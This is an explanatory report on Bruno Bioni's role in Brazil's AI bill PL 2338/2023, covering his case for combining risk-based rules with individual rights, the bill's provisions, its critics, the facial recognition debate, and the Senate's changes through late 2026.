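# Bruno Bioni on Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 and rights-based AI regulation

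## Who Bruno Bioni is and how Brazil's AI bill came about

Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in data protection, the law on what companies and public bodies may do with personal information. In 2022 he sat on the commission of jurists that Brazil's Senate set up to draft a law on artificial intelligence. Its draft became PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei* means "bill"), the country's main AI bill. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. As of late November 2026, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, had not yet voted on it.

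Bioni argues for combining two ways of regulating AI. Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses that could cause more harm, so the rules are stricter for a system that screens job applicants than for a spam filter. Rights-based regulation gives people affected by AI enforceable rights, such as the right to have a decision explained or reviewed. PL 2338/2023 includes both. In *Temas centrais de regulação de IA*, a position paper on AI regulation, Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) consider it a strength of the bill that some of its rights apply regardless of a system's risk.

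### A career in data protection

Bioni has a master's degree in civil law and a doctorate in commercial law from the University of São Paulo. *Bruno Bioni*, his speaker biography for the international privacy and data protection conference CPDP, also lists study visits to the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national data protection authorities coordinate their work, and to the Council of Europe's data protection department. He was a visiting researcher at the University of Ottawa and teaches at ESPM and IDP-SP in Brazil.

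He has written two books on subjects he later took up in his work on AI. *Personal Data Protection: the function and limits of consent* is about how far a person's consent can protect them. *Data Regulation and Protection: the principle of accountability* is about the duty of those who process data to show others that the risks are under control. He also co-edited the *Tratado de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, a large treatise on Brazilian data protection law. Two of his fellow editors, Danilo Doneda and Laura Schertel Mendes, joined him on the commission of jurists, so much of the AI draft came from people who had spent years working on personal data.

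Bioni is the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, a school that runs privacy courses and a non-profit research association. The association publishes studies and technical notes, trains decision-makers, and campaigns on legislation. It says it is concerned with social inequality and imbalances of power as much as with privacy. The philanthropic organisation Luminate, the campaign group Eko and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation funded the AI project behind the 2023 position paper. Bioni then shared the directorship with Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli, who have published extensively on AI under their own names. Their texts are evidence of the organisation's position, but only indirect evidence of Bioni's own views.

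According to CPDP, Bioni has also served on the National Data Protection Council and on a committee on digital integrity and platform transparency at the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections. CPDP also says he has co-chaired a task force on inclusive digital transformation for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20.

### The data protection law behind the AI bill

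Brazil enacted its general data protection law, the LGPD (Law 13.709/2018), in August 2018, and it took effect in September 2020. It covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person, on paper or by computer, by a company or the state. It also applies to foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in Brazil. It does not cover purely private use, journalism, public security or criminal investigation.

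Anyone who wants to use personal data needs one of ten legal grounds. Consent is the best known, and others include a legal obligation, the performance of a contract, the protection of someone's life and the protection of credit. The most flexible is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data for its own purposes without asking, as long as the person's rights do not outweigh those purposes. For sensitive data such as health records, religion or fingerprints, the list is shorter and excludes legitimate interest.

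The law also gives people the right to see and correct the data others hold about them, and in some cases to have it deleted. Article 20, which bears directly on AI, lets a person ask for a review of a fully automated decision that affects their interests, such as a refusal of credit. The 2018 text required a human to carry out the review, but that requirement was lost in 2019, when the president vetoed Congress's attempt to keep it. Brazilians therefore had a rather weak right to contest automated decisions before anyone drafted an AI bill.

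The national data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces the LGPD. It can issue warnings, order a company to stop using data, and impose fines of up to 2 percent of the company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. Bioni sits on the National Data Protection Council, which advises the ANPD on policy but has no enforcement power and no say over individual cases. Three of the council's 23 seats are for civil society organisations.

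In February 2022, Constitutional Amendment 115 added the protection of personal data, "including in digital media", to the fundamental rights in Article 5 of the constitution. Until then the right had rested on the LGPD and on a 2020 ruling in which the Supreme Court derived it from older guarantees of privacy and liberty. Congress can repeal a statute by an ordinary vote, but it may not abolish an Article 5 right even by constitutional amendment, and courts can strike down a later law that leaves the right without substance. An AI law must respect that limit because so many AI systems use personal data.

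Bioni and Rielli also wrote a chapter on how the LGPD grew out of negotiation between government, business, academics and civil society, for *Data Protection: context, narratives and founding elements*, a volume Bioni organised. That experience seems to have shaped what he expects of AI legislation. In the 2023 position paper, Bioni and colleagues criticise PL 2338/2023 because, unlike the LGPD, it has no chapter that sets out a programme of public policy and ties it to institutions in which the different sectors take part.

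### The commission of jurists

In September 2021 the Chamber passed PL 21/2020, an earlier AI bill that consisted mostly of general principles. Wilson Center's *AI Regulation Still Lagging In Brazil*, an article from early 2023, reports that the Chamber rushed the bill through and that some legal experts thought "deregulation bill" was a better name for it. In early 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of eighteen jurists to write a replacement for the bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who puts the text together.

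The commission worked for 240 days and, according to the official justification of PL 2338/2023, heard more than seventy specialists. Zanatta and Bioni's *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill* adds that the commission received over 100 suggestions from interested parties and held international seminars with researchers in computer science, philosophy, sociology and law. In December 2022, the commission gave the Senate a report of more than 900 pages with a draft law of 45 articles.

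OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before. By then the jurists had nearly finished their work, and they had older uses of AI in mind. According to the Wilson Center article, the draft had three main parts: citizens' rights, the classification of risks, and the governance duties and penalties that back them up. People would have a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system, to get an explanation of its decisions, and to contest those that had legal consequences or significantly affected their interests.

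The draft listed 14 high-risk purposes, which it allowed under stricter obligations. They included deciding who gets social assistance, screening candidates for promotion or dismissal, and keeping water and electricity supplies running. The draft prohibited uses of excessive risk, such as the state scoring citizens on their social behaviour to decide their access to public services. It also prohibited facial recognition for public security, except where a law or a judge allowed it, for example to search for missing persons. The fines followed the LGPD's figures of 2 percent of revenue and 50 million reais.

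Brazil had particular reasons to care about facial recognition. The article describes how police in Rio de Janeiro arrested a black woman in 2019, during a pilot project in Copacabana, because a camera had matched her face to that of a suspect who had been in prison since 2015. Bioni and colleagues point to a related Brazilian feature of the bill, which takes its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism. The convention has constitutional status in Brazil.

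It is hard to establish how much of the draft is Bioni's own. He was one of the commission's eighteen members and not its rapporteur, so it would be a mistake to read the 45 articles as his personal programme. His role as a public advocate of the text is much clearer. He told The Brazilian Report, the news outlet that first ran the Wilson Center piece, that the commission had produced "practically a library on the subject", useful for debates beyond the bill. In the same interview he warned against both demonising and romanticising AI, and said the answer depended on context and use.

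When Pacheco filed the draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023, Zanatta and Bioni welcomed it in a joint note on behalf of Data Privacy Brasil. In a separate statement within the note, Bioni praised the proposal for avoiding "the trap of false trade-offs", above all the idea that regulation would stifle innovation. He placed the bill within a worldwide movement that he said included the European Union, the United States, Canada, UNESCO and the OECD. The position paper, also from 2023, likewise describes PL 2338/2023 as the closest of Brazil's AI bills to the international trend. Its assessment is informed and does find faults, but it isn't an outsider's, because one of the paper's three authors had helped to draft the bill.

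### The bill in Congress

The Senate gave the bill to a special committee, which approved it on 5 December 2024. Brasil de Fato, a left-leaning newspaper, reported that senators had submitted nearly 200 amendments. It also reported that the committee vote was symbolic, with no record of individual votes, and followed a deal between the party blocs. The full Senate passed the bill under an urgency procedure on 10 December. Paula Guedes, who had written the position paper with Bioni and Marina Garrote, spoke to the newspaper for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. She said the text secured a minimum of safety and that the Chamber would have to take up further amendments.

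In Brazil, a bill that starts in one house of Congress goes to the other for review. If the Chamber passes the Senate's text unchanged, it goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. If the Chamber rejects the text, the bill fails. If the Chamber amends it, the changes go back to the Senate, which can accept or reject them but cannot add new ones. Because PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate, senators make the final decision in Congress on any changes, and they may reject the Chamber's amendments if the two houses have not first reached an understanding.

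The Chamber had set up its own special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from the state of Paraíba, as rapporteur. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, he gave three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the floor, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

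On 1 October, the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached (*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The Chamber routinely attaches bills on the same subject so that they move together, though this gives a rapporteur more material to review and more sponsors to satisfy.

The AI bill did not get a quick vote after the elections. On 23 November the columnist Matheus Leitão (2026) wrote in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* that it had stalled. He blames an organised group of deputies aligned with the large technology platforms, which he says managed to delay both the AI bill and a bill on competition in digital markets. The episodes he describes in most detail concern the competition bill, which the deputy Nikolas Ferreira attacked as a path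 to censorship. In June, Motta had attributed the AI bill's delay to an unfinished report and the lack of an agreement with the Senate. His explanation is at least as well supported as Leitão's, and the two are compatible. The Chamber has since passed the competition bill and sent it to the Senate, as Vilanova (2026) reported on 3 December in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*.

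Little time remains in the present legislature. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso* lists only the 2027 budget as a priority. The recess begins on 23 December and the newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027, according to Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*. The bill would survive the change because the Chamber's rules, which shelve many unfinished proposals when a legislature ends, exempt those that came from the Senate. Special committees are not exempt, so if the deputies do not vote in December, Ribeiro's committee will lapse and the new Chamber will have to decide who takes over the report.

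## His case for joining risk rules with individual rights

Bioni's argument about AI begins with his book on consent, where he explains why clicking "I agree" protects people poorly. Hardly anyone can read the terms of every service they use, and even a careful reader cannot foresee what a company will infer after combining their data with other people's. People benefit from agreeing immediately, while the harm comes later and is hard to trace. Refusing usually means doing without the service. Bioni considers these people especially vulnerable, much as consumer law regards some buyers, and concludes that the law cannot leave their protection to individual choice.

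He still thinks consent can work when the request is specific, the person has a real alternative and the technology makes a preference easy to express, as with a browser setting that refuses tracking on every site. But the law also has to set limits that apply regardless of what a person has agreed to. For instance, information that a patient gives a doctor should not end up somewhere the patient would never expect.

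His second book is about the organisations that hold the data. Data protection law gives them considerable discretion, for example when they rely on legitimate interest, and requires accountability in return. Bioni and colleagues take the idea of informational co-deliberation from this book and present it as a complement to each person's control over their own data. Under co-deliberation, the people who bear a risk help decide whether it is acceptable.

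Automated decisions make both problems worse. A job applicant whose CV goes through a screening program has less choice than a customer, since refusing means not applying, and the employer may not know why the program ranked the CV low. Article 20 of the LGPD lets the applicant request a review and ask for the criteria behind the decision, within the limits of trade secrecy. But since the 2019 veto, a company can answer a review request by running the data through another program. If a recruiter glanced at the ranking before sending the rejections, the employer can also argue that the decision was not fully automated and that the article does not apply.

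The 2023 position paper proposes "informational due process", citing a 2020 text by Bioni and Martins. The idea is borrowed from court procedure, where people must be able to learn the case against them and reply to it before or after a decision that affects them. On this view, a correct result isn't enough if nobody outside the company can examine how it was reached.

### The difficult equation

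Bioni applied these ideas to the AI bill at a Senate hearing on 17 October 2023. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he called reconciling a risk-based approach with a rights-based one a "difficult equation" that the bill tried to outline.

Each approach has a weakness on its own. The position paper, following the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, describes a model of risk regulation that developed in American administrative law between the 1960s and the 1980s. Regulators multiplied the probability of a harm by its severity and decided how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits. In the 1970s, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration set an acceptable level for diethylstilbestrol, which causes cancer. A regulator who treated hiring software this way might accept a tool that wrongly rejects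 a small share of applicants because it saves employers a lot of time. The rejected applicants would then have no claim. Bioni and colleagues make the point more mildly, saying that risk regulation should strengthen the rights of affected people, not weaken them.

A law made up only of rights has the opposite fault, because it requires the same procedures for every system. At the hearing, Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, contrasted a spam filter with a facial recognition system that can get someone arrested.

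Bioni also addressed those who preferred a law of general principles, as in PL 21/2020. He saw no conflict between principles and procedures. He argued that a principle of non-discrimination would be useless without rights to explanation and transparency, or algorithmic impact assessments, to put it into practice. This is probably the most persuasive part of his testimony, because a principle that forbids bias is of little use to an applicant who suspects it but cannot find out how the program ranked her.

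### Rights, duties and prohibitions in the 2023 text

The bill that Pacheco (2023) filed as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* has a chapter on rights before its provisions on risk. Article numbers here refer to that text, which the Senate later changed.

| Right | Articles | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| To know in advance that a system is automated, what it does and who operates it | 5 (I), 7 | Any system that affects the person |
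| To an explanation of a decision, prediction or recommendation | 5 (II), 8 | Any system that affects the person |
| To fair treatment and the correction of discriminatory bias | 5 (V), 12 | Any system that affects the person |
| To privacy and data protection | 5 (VI) | Any system, under existing law |
| To contest a result and have it reviewed | 5 (III), 9 | Results with relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests |
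| To human intervention or review | 5 (IV), 10 | The same results as for article 9 |
| To a final decision by a human | 11 | Results that are hard to reverse or could endanger life or physical safety |

The rights in articles 9 to 11 depend on how a system's result affects a person, whether or not the system is classed as high-risk. For example, the bill's list of high-risk purposes does not include a social network's moderation software. Yet a user whose account the software deletes could contest the deletion under article 9 if the loss seriously affected her interests. This protects people from gaps in the list, which no legislature can make complete.

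Article 10 also restores the right to human review that was removed from the LGPD, and extends it to decisions that are only partly automated. The one exception is when human review is demonstrably impossible, in which case the operator must find another effective way to reconsider the decision. Bioni and colleagues count the general right to human participation in article 5 among the rights that apply at every level of risk. Article 10 is narrower, since a person can demand a review only when the result is significant enough.

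Unlike the rights, the duties depend on a system's risk class. Before a system goes on the market, its supplier must assess it and record its class (article 13). Article 19 requires everyone who supplies or operates AI to take some basic measures, including transparency, information security and the prevention of bias in the data. For high-risk systems, article 20 adds technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests and supervisors who can overrule the system or switch it off. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems are also liable for damage even without fault, while for other systems fault is presumed unless they disprove it (article 27).

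The prohibitions in article 14 are at the top. They cover social scoring by the state, subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, and systems that exploit weaknesses such as age or disability to the same end. At the hearing Bioni called such risks "non-negotiable" because they touch rights essential to the social contract, and he mentioned cognitive manipulation and the addiction of children and adolescents. But the bill forbids state scoring only where it is "illegitimate or disproportionate", so the authorities would still have to weigh interests when applying the ban.

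### A CV screener and a chatbot

At the hearing, Bioni compared a system that filters and evaluates CVs, and so affects a person's access to the labour market, with one that automates a simple chatbot on a website. He noted that the two may use the same technology, sometimes trained on the same technical parameters, but argued that the CV system calls for a greater duty of care.

Under the bill, the supplier of each product must make the preliminary assessment. The screener falls under article 17 (III), which lists the recruitment, filtering and evaluation of candidates among the high-risk purposes. A chatbot that tells customers a shop's opening hours matches nothing on the list, so it falls into the residual class. Its supplier must keep a record of that conclusion, and the supervising authority can overrule the conclusion. The same program would become high-risk under article 17 (V), on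 creditworthiness, if a bank used it to decide who could borrow.

The shop then has to meet the basic duties of article 19. Its customers have a right to know they are talking to a machine. They could also ask why it recommended a particular product, and the shop would have to explain for free within 15 days, a deadline it could extend once by another 15 days. That seems a lot to ask of a small shop, but it follows from giving people a right that does not depend on risk.

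The employer and the supplier of the screening program owe all this and the high-risk duties. A rejected applicant could ask which factors counted against her and how much the program contributed to the decision. She could then correct wrong data, contest the result and ask for a person to look at her CV. Article 9 also expressly allows her to object that the program relied on statistically unreliable methods or took no proper account of her as an individual.

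Bias is the most likely reason for her to object. Mendes reminded the senators that Amazon had long hired mostly men for certain jobs, and that a hiring system trained on those records discriminated by gender. Article 4 (VI) of the bill defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference whose purpose or effect is to deny people equal rights because of personal characteristics such as race, gender, age, disability, social class or geographic origin. This would cover a program that marks down CVs from women's colleges, even if nobody had intended the result. Under article 4 (VII), indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or criterion can put members of a particular group at a disadvantage, unless it has a reasonable and legitimate justification.

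Suppose the screener prefers applicants who live near the office. The criterion mentions neither race nor class, but in a city where poorer and black residents live mostly on the outskirts, it would put both groups at a disadvantage. The employer would have to justify it, which might be easy when hiring a technician for emergency calls but very hard when hiring an accountant who works from home. The two definitions overlap, since the first also covers effects, and courts would have to decide which cases allow a justification. Article 12 makes this less urgent by accepting reasonable and demonstrated grounds for treating people differently in general.

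Article 12 also applies to the chatbot. If it offered worse terms to customers whose spelling suggested they came from the north-east, its low-risk classification would be no defence. Combining the two approaches helps people most in cases like this, because the chatbot would have received hardly any scrutiny under a law based only on risk classes.

### Impact assessments and the environmental model

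The bill also requires an algorithmic impact assessment for the CV screener, with at least four stages: preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring (article 24). The assessors must have technical, scientific and legal knowledge and enough independence to do the work. They consider how likely each harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to remedy. If the harm might be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence.

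Bioni and colleagues want companies to publish at least a version of such assessments, the affected groups to take part in them, and the assessments to cover social rights as well as individual ones. An assessment of the screener would then cover both whether it treats each applicant fairly and what happens to the local labour market if every large employer buys the same product.

The bill makes the conclusions of impact assessments public, within the limits of trade secrecy (article 26), and provides for an open database of high-risk systems (article 43). Neither the LGPD nor the EU's data protection regulation obliges companies to publish their data protection impact assessments. The position paper reports Kaminski's doubt that firms will really reduce risks if nobody outside can see their analysis. The position paper also calls the bill timid on social rights, since it does not expressly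 make work or the environment part of the assessment.

The paper leaves open whether an assessment should count benefits. It reports a Council of Europe committee's view that an assessment should look for possible human rights violations and leave any weighing against benefits to a later decision. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and article 24 of the bill both include benefits. The committee's approach fits Bioni's case better, because when benefits and harms appear in the same document, a company can easily argue that its savings outweigh a violated right.

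These demands are modeled on environmental law. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires that a project be assessed before it starts and that the assessment be published for debate. Brazil goes further. It holds public hearings as part of environmental impact studies, and officials, businesses and civil society sit together on federal, state and municipal environmental councils that can set rules.

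Bioni made the same comparison for MIT Sloan Management Review, which asked a panel of experts whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. He thought they were not. Managing risk is a collective effort, he wrote, in environmental protection and food safety as much as in AI, and its quality depends on public scrutiny. Because companies know far more about their systems than anyone else, he thought the pressing question was whether society was expanding its capacity to manage risk democratically, and warned that otherwise "this technology may lead to technocracy". He worries that specialists in companies and agencies will decide which risks other people have to bear, and that a risk-based law will make their choices look like technical findings.

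The same concern explains why he values the bill's provision for changing the risk classes. He told the senators that the bill avoids a rigid definition of excessive or high risk, and that reclassification must involve business, civil society and academia. In his view this makes it harder for any one interest to capture the regulator. Article 18 lets the authority add new uses to the lists on the basis of nine criteria, including the number of people affected and harm that a similar system has already caused. It must first hold a public consultation and a hearing, and analyse the likely impact of the change. His description does not fit reclassification under article 13, however, where the authority only has to notify the company in advance before moving a single product into a higher class.

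### Who would take part, and with what effect

The position paper rates the bill "high" for democratic supervision. That looks generous, because the bill leaves much of the participation optional. The authority "may" require companies to involve affected groups in an impact assessment, depending on the risk and the size of the company (article 24). The published conclusions must describe the participation "if it occurred" (article 26). Article 25 does require public participation when a company updates its assessment, even if only in a simplified form. The requirement is therefore firmer for updates than for the original assessment, and by the time of an update a screening system may already have sorted thousands of CVs.

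The bill sets stricter rules for the public sector. A city government would have to hold a consultation and a public hearing before using the screener to fill its own posts, and would have to disclose the data, the general logic and the test results (article 21). If the assessment found serious risks that the city could not remove or substantially reduce, it would have to stop using the system. Article 21 does not automatically require a private employer to stop, although the authority could suspend a system as a penalty.

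It is also unclear who would speak for the people affected. Job applicants do not know one another, and most will deal with a given employer only once. Trade unions, black and women's organisations and digital rights groups could represent them, but reading technical documents and attending hearings takes staff and money, and the bill does not specify who would pay. Companies can treat the work as a business expense. Without public funding, the participants may therefore be mostly companies and a few professional organisations such as Data Privacy Brasil. Consultation, which is Bioni's answer to technocracy, would then only add some more experts to the process.

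Those who do take part would have little power over the result. The bill does not require a company to answer their objections or change its product in response, and it gives them no vote. An environmental council with seats and rule-making powers is a much stronger institution. Bioni and colleagues seem aware of the difference, since they complain that the bill lacks a policy chapter.

Individual rights make up for some of this. An employer may ignore a comment in a consultation, but it must deal with an applicant who invokes article 9 or 10, and she can go to court if it refuses. Yet these rights depend on one person's time and knowledge, a weakness Bioni also found in consent. An applicant has to suspect that something went wrong, ask for an explanation, wait up to 30 days for it and then contest a rejection for a job that someone else may already have. Article 6 offers a way round this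 by also allowing collective claims, so an association could challenge the screener on behalf of everyone the screener rejected.

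## Those who want a lighter law and those who want a stricter one

Hardly anyone in the Brazilian debate opposes having an AI law. Fabricio da Mota Alves, who served with Bioni on the commission of jurists, told senators on 17 October 2023 that the Chamber had settled whether to regulate AI when it passed PL 21/2020, and that the remaining question was how (Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). Many business representatives want fewer and more general rules than those in PL 2338/2023, while digital rights groups want more prohibitions.

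### The case for a lighter law

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's bill, PL 21/2020, combines general principles with supervision by the bodies already responsible for each sector. These bodies are to write specific rules for AI only where strictly necessary.

Patrícia Peck, president of the digital ethics institute iStart, argued for similar restraint at a hearing on 26 October. She said in Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) that technology changes faster than Congress can legislate, so detailed rules soon become obsolete. She had been testing ways to tell a person from an AI impersonating one, which may require a lot of data, perhaps even a heartbeat. A rule that always keeps data collection to a minimum could therefore hinder fraud protection.

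Peck wanted the law to set out principles and a few basic duties, and to prioritize sectors such as smart cars, health and video surveillance. She said more than 21 countries had started with a limited part of the subject. Her focus on sectors is reasonable because a health regulator assessing diagnostic software can judge its risks more precisely than a legislator writing rules for diagnosis, hiring and policing at once.

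Marcela Mattiuzzo, who spoke for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition and consumer law, made an objection to the bill that challenges the core of Bioni's case. She agreed that duties should rise with risk. But she said the bill justified its new rights largely by the risk of discrimination, then gave people the same rights against every system, with no guidance on how to adapt them to different levels of risk. The shop with the chatbot in the earlier example has this problem.

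Such duties would burden small firms most. To classify a hiring program, a company with ten employees needs much the same legal advice as one with ten thousand, but has far less revenue to pay for it. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta*, a 2025 study by the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, lists what companies would have to do under the Senate's text: map and classify all their AI systems, set up controls, assess impacts, and consider insurance and an ethics committee. The study supports the argument about small firms but doesn't estimate what these duties would cost.

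Its sharpest criticism concerns liability. Bernardo Grossi, who wrote the chapter on it, points out that the Civil Code already imposes liability without fault for risky activities, and the consumer code does so for defective products and services. He thinks a parallel regime for AI could produce conflicting interpretations and that specific rules may be unnecessary. He would have liked a debate on compulsory insurance, which could protect victims better and make costs more predictable for companies. Other contributors are friendlier to the bill. Tatiana Bhering Roxo, for instance, calls the governance rules challenging but says regulation has to exist and companies have to comply with it.

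### Bioni's replies and the evidence on innovation

Bioni's main reply to the advocates of principles is that a principle has no effect without procedures. Mota Alves added that PL 2338/2023 has principles too, and that Brazilian courts often depart from even clearly worded statutes. Vague wording would give them more room to do so. According to Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo who also served on the commission, defenders of PL 21/2020 thought the newer bill's detailed governance rules could hold back investment, while defenders of PL 2338/2023 thought a law of mere principles would leave investors without legal certainty.

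The Chamber's haste in passing PL 21/2020 is a weaker argument against the bill. Mota Alves said the deputies had held several public hearings, and Fernanda Rodrigues of IRIS, an internet research institute, told senators that IRIS had taken part in them. Hearings with invited experts are less open than a public consultation, but they still allow some outside input.

Bioni called it a trap to treat a coordinating authority as the rival of decentralised regulation. He wanted one body that oversees the whole field to set minimum standards, which each sector could then raise to suit its needs. This answers Peck rather well. The central bank can supervise a credit program and the health agency can supervise a diagnostic one, but no sector agency oversees hiring across the economy, so a purely sectoral law could leave the CV screener without a supervisor.

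He also told the senators that innovation is a marathon, not a 100-metre sprint. Without minimum guarantees, he argued, people lose trust in both economic exchange and the technology. His argument is plausible for products that customers can refuse, such as a medical app. It is less convincing for the CV screener, because the employer chooses it and applicants have to put up with it. An employer can save money with a program that nobody trusts. That is a good reason to give applicants rights, but it does not show that those rights help innovation.

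Data Privacy Brasil's *Regulation Won’t Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*, an unsigned 2025 article, argues that broad laws such as the consumer code and the LGPD have not harmed the market economy. It also cites health care, civil aviation and finance as heavily regulated sectors that are among the most innovative. Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, came out of cooperation between the central bank and financial institutions, and the article argues that the AI bill follows the same logic.

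These examples refute the claim that regulation always prevents innovation. They can't show how much innovation a particular rule prevents, because nobody knows what Brazilian companies would have built without the LGPD. Regulated sectors may also innovate for other reasons, such as large profits or public research money. Pix is the least helpful comparison, since the central bank created a new service and required the large banks to offer it. Its success shows what a capable public body can build, but it is little evidence of how impact assessments would affect a software start-up.

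Data Privacy Brasil also asked ChatGPT to play a lobbyist who opposes any AI regulation and to produce three quick and simple arguments for deputies. It answered that regulation kills innovation, that the market regulates itself better, and that people who don't understand technology would write the rules. The organisation found these arguments close to what it often hears in the debate. But the prompt asked for simple arguments, and the answers include neither Peck's point about obsolescence nor Mattiuzzo's about scaling.

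The article is more convincing when it argues that a law is not enough. It recommends that Congress align regulation with the Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA), the federal programme for AI research, infrastructure and public services. The science ministry coordinates the plan, which foresees about 23 billion reais of spending from 2024 to 2028. Ibrac had asked for something similar in 2023, when Mattiuzzo warned that Brazil was writing rules before it had decided what it wanted from AI. She noted that Canada had begun its strategic discussion in 2017 and South Korea in 2019. Maranhão said Brazil could merely apply foreign models or try to lead in models for Portuguese. Trying to lead would take heavy investment, which neither a light law nor a strict one would provide.

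### Police facial recognition and the case for bans

The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, to which IRIS belongs, wants the law to ban some uses of AI. Rodrigues argued for this at the 26 October hearing. She agreed with Bioni that principles are not enough and that lawmakers don't have to choose between innovation and regulation. She also wanted the risk classes to reflect Brazilian conditions, including racism in policing and the criminal justice system. She thought the harm from predictive policing and from facial recognition for public security far exceeded any benefit. In a technical note, the coalition also proposed banning credit scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and emotion recognition.

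Nine days earlier, Mendes had told the senators that 90 percent of those arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were black, citing Pablo Nunes. Nunes, who studies public security, published the figure in November 2019 with the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups. They counted 151 arrests between March and October of that year, most in Bahia and Rio de Janeiro. They could establish race in only 42 cases, and 38 of those people (90.5 percent) were black.

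The sample is small and comes from the first months of police use, so the figure can't be taken as today's rate. Still, just over half of Brazilians describe themselves as black or brown, and the gap between that share and the figure is too wide to dismiss. The count cannot establish whether the software misidentifies black people more often, because it also includes arrests after correct matches. If the police and courts already pursue black suspects more than white ones, an accurate camera will reproduce that pattern.

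The cause of the disparity matters for the choice between a ban and a moratorium. A moratorium suspends the technology until certain conditions are met, such as a specific law, independent tests or better oversight. It makes sense if the main problem is faulty software. Rodrigues's argument leads to a ban, because better software would only make an unjust system more efficient. But a ban would also stop the police from using cameras to look for a kidnapped child.

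Article 15 of the 2023 bill was closer to a moratorium, because the police would have had to wait for Congress to pass a specific federal law before using continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces. Even then, they would have needed a judge's authorisation and could have used it only for certain purposes. Bioni had helped to draft this compromise. At the hearing he named illegal arrests through facial recognition among the harms of AI, but did not call for a complete ban. Throughout 2024 his organisation went further and opposed the use of remote facial recognition, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024).

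The Senate's text prohibits real-time identification in public spaces but has four groups of exceptions. The police may use it in a criminal investigation if a judge has agreed, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other means will do. They may use it to search for victims and missing people or to respond to a grave threat to life. They may also use it when someone is caught committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, provided they inform a judge immediately.

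The last group covers escaped defendants, arrest warrants and court-ordered restrictions. It leaves little of the prohibition, because a camera used to find people with outstanding warrants has to scan everyone who walks past. The authority must review the system's inferences, which might prevent a wrongful arrest like the one in Copacabana in 2019, but the police would no longer have to wait for a separate law.

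### What the Senate changed

| Provision | Bill as filed in 2023 | Senate text of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a result | Any system that affects the person | High-risk systems |
| Contesting a result and human review | Any result with relevant legal effects or a significant impact | High-risk systems |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for every supplier | Voluntary for most systems, compulsory for high-risk, general-purpose and generative ones |
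| Predicting from a person's traits or past whether they will commit a crime | High risk | Prohibited |
| Autonomous weapons | Not among the prohibitions | Prohibited |
| Emotion recognition | Not listed by name | High risk |
| Creditworthiness | High risk | Not in the list that Zanatta and Rielli give |

The coalition got its ban on autonomous weapons and much of what it wanted on predictive policing, but not bans on emotion recognition or credit scoring. The text is not entirely clear even on crime prediction, because its high-risk list includes profiling by administrative authorities to predict violations of the law.

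The first two rows matter most for Bioni's case. Under the Senate's text, people have rights to information about the use of AI, to privacy and data protection, and to non-discrimination, whatever the system's risk. They can demand an explanation, contest a result or ask for human review only when the system is high-risk. This largely meets Mattiuzzo's objection, and the shop would not have to explain its chatbot's recommendations. But people affected by a system missing from the high-risk list would lose these protections. The social network user from the earlier example, whose account the software deletes, would have to rely on the weaker article 20 of the LGPD.

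Hortência Ricarte, who wrote FIEMG's chapter on rights, warns of the same gap, since a system can significantly affect people without being high-risk. She still accepts the restriction because human review of every automated decision could be expensive and complex. Her colleague Henrique Cunha Souza Lima adds that a system on the high-risk list counts as high-risk only if it really influences the outcome. So an employer could argue that its screening system only advises the recruiter, much as it can under the LGPD today.

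Making the assessment voluntary creates another problem, because a company must assess a high-risk system but may not know the system is high-risk until it has assessed it. Careful companies will check anyway, but a careless company can skip the assessment and say it saw no reason to do one.

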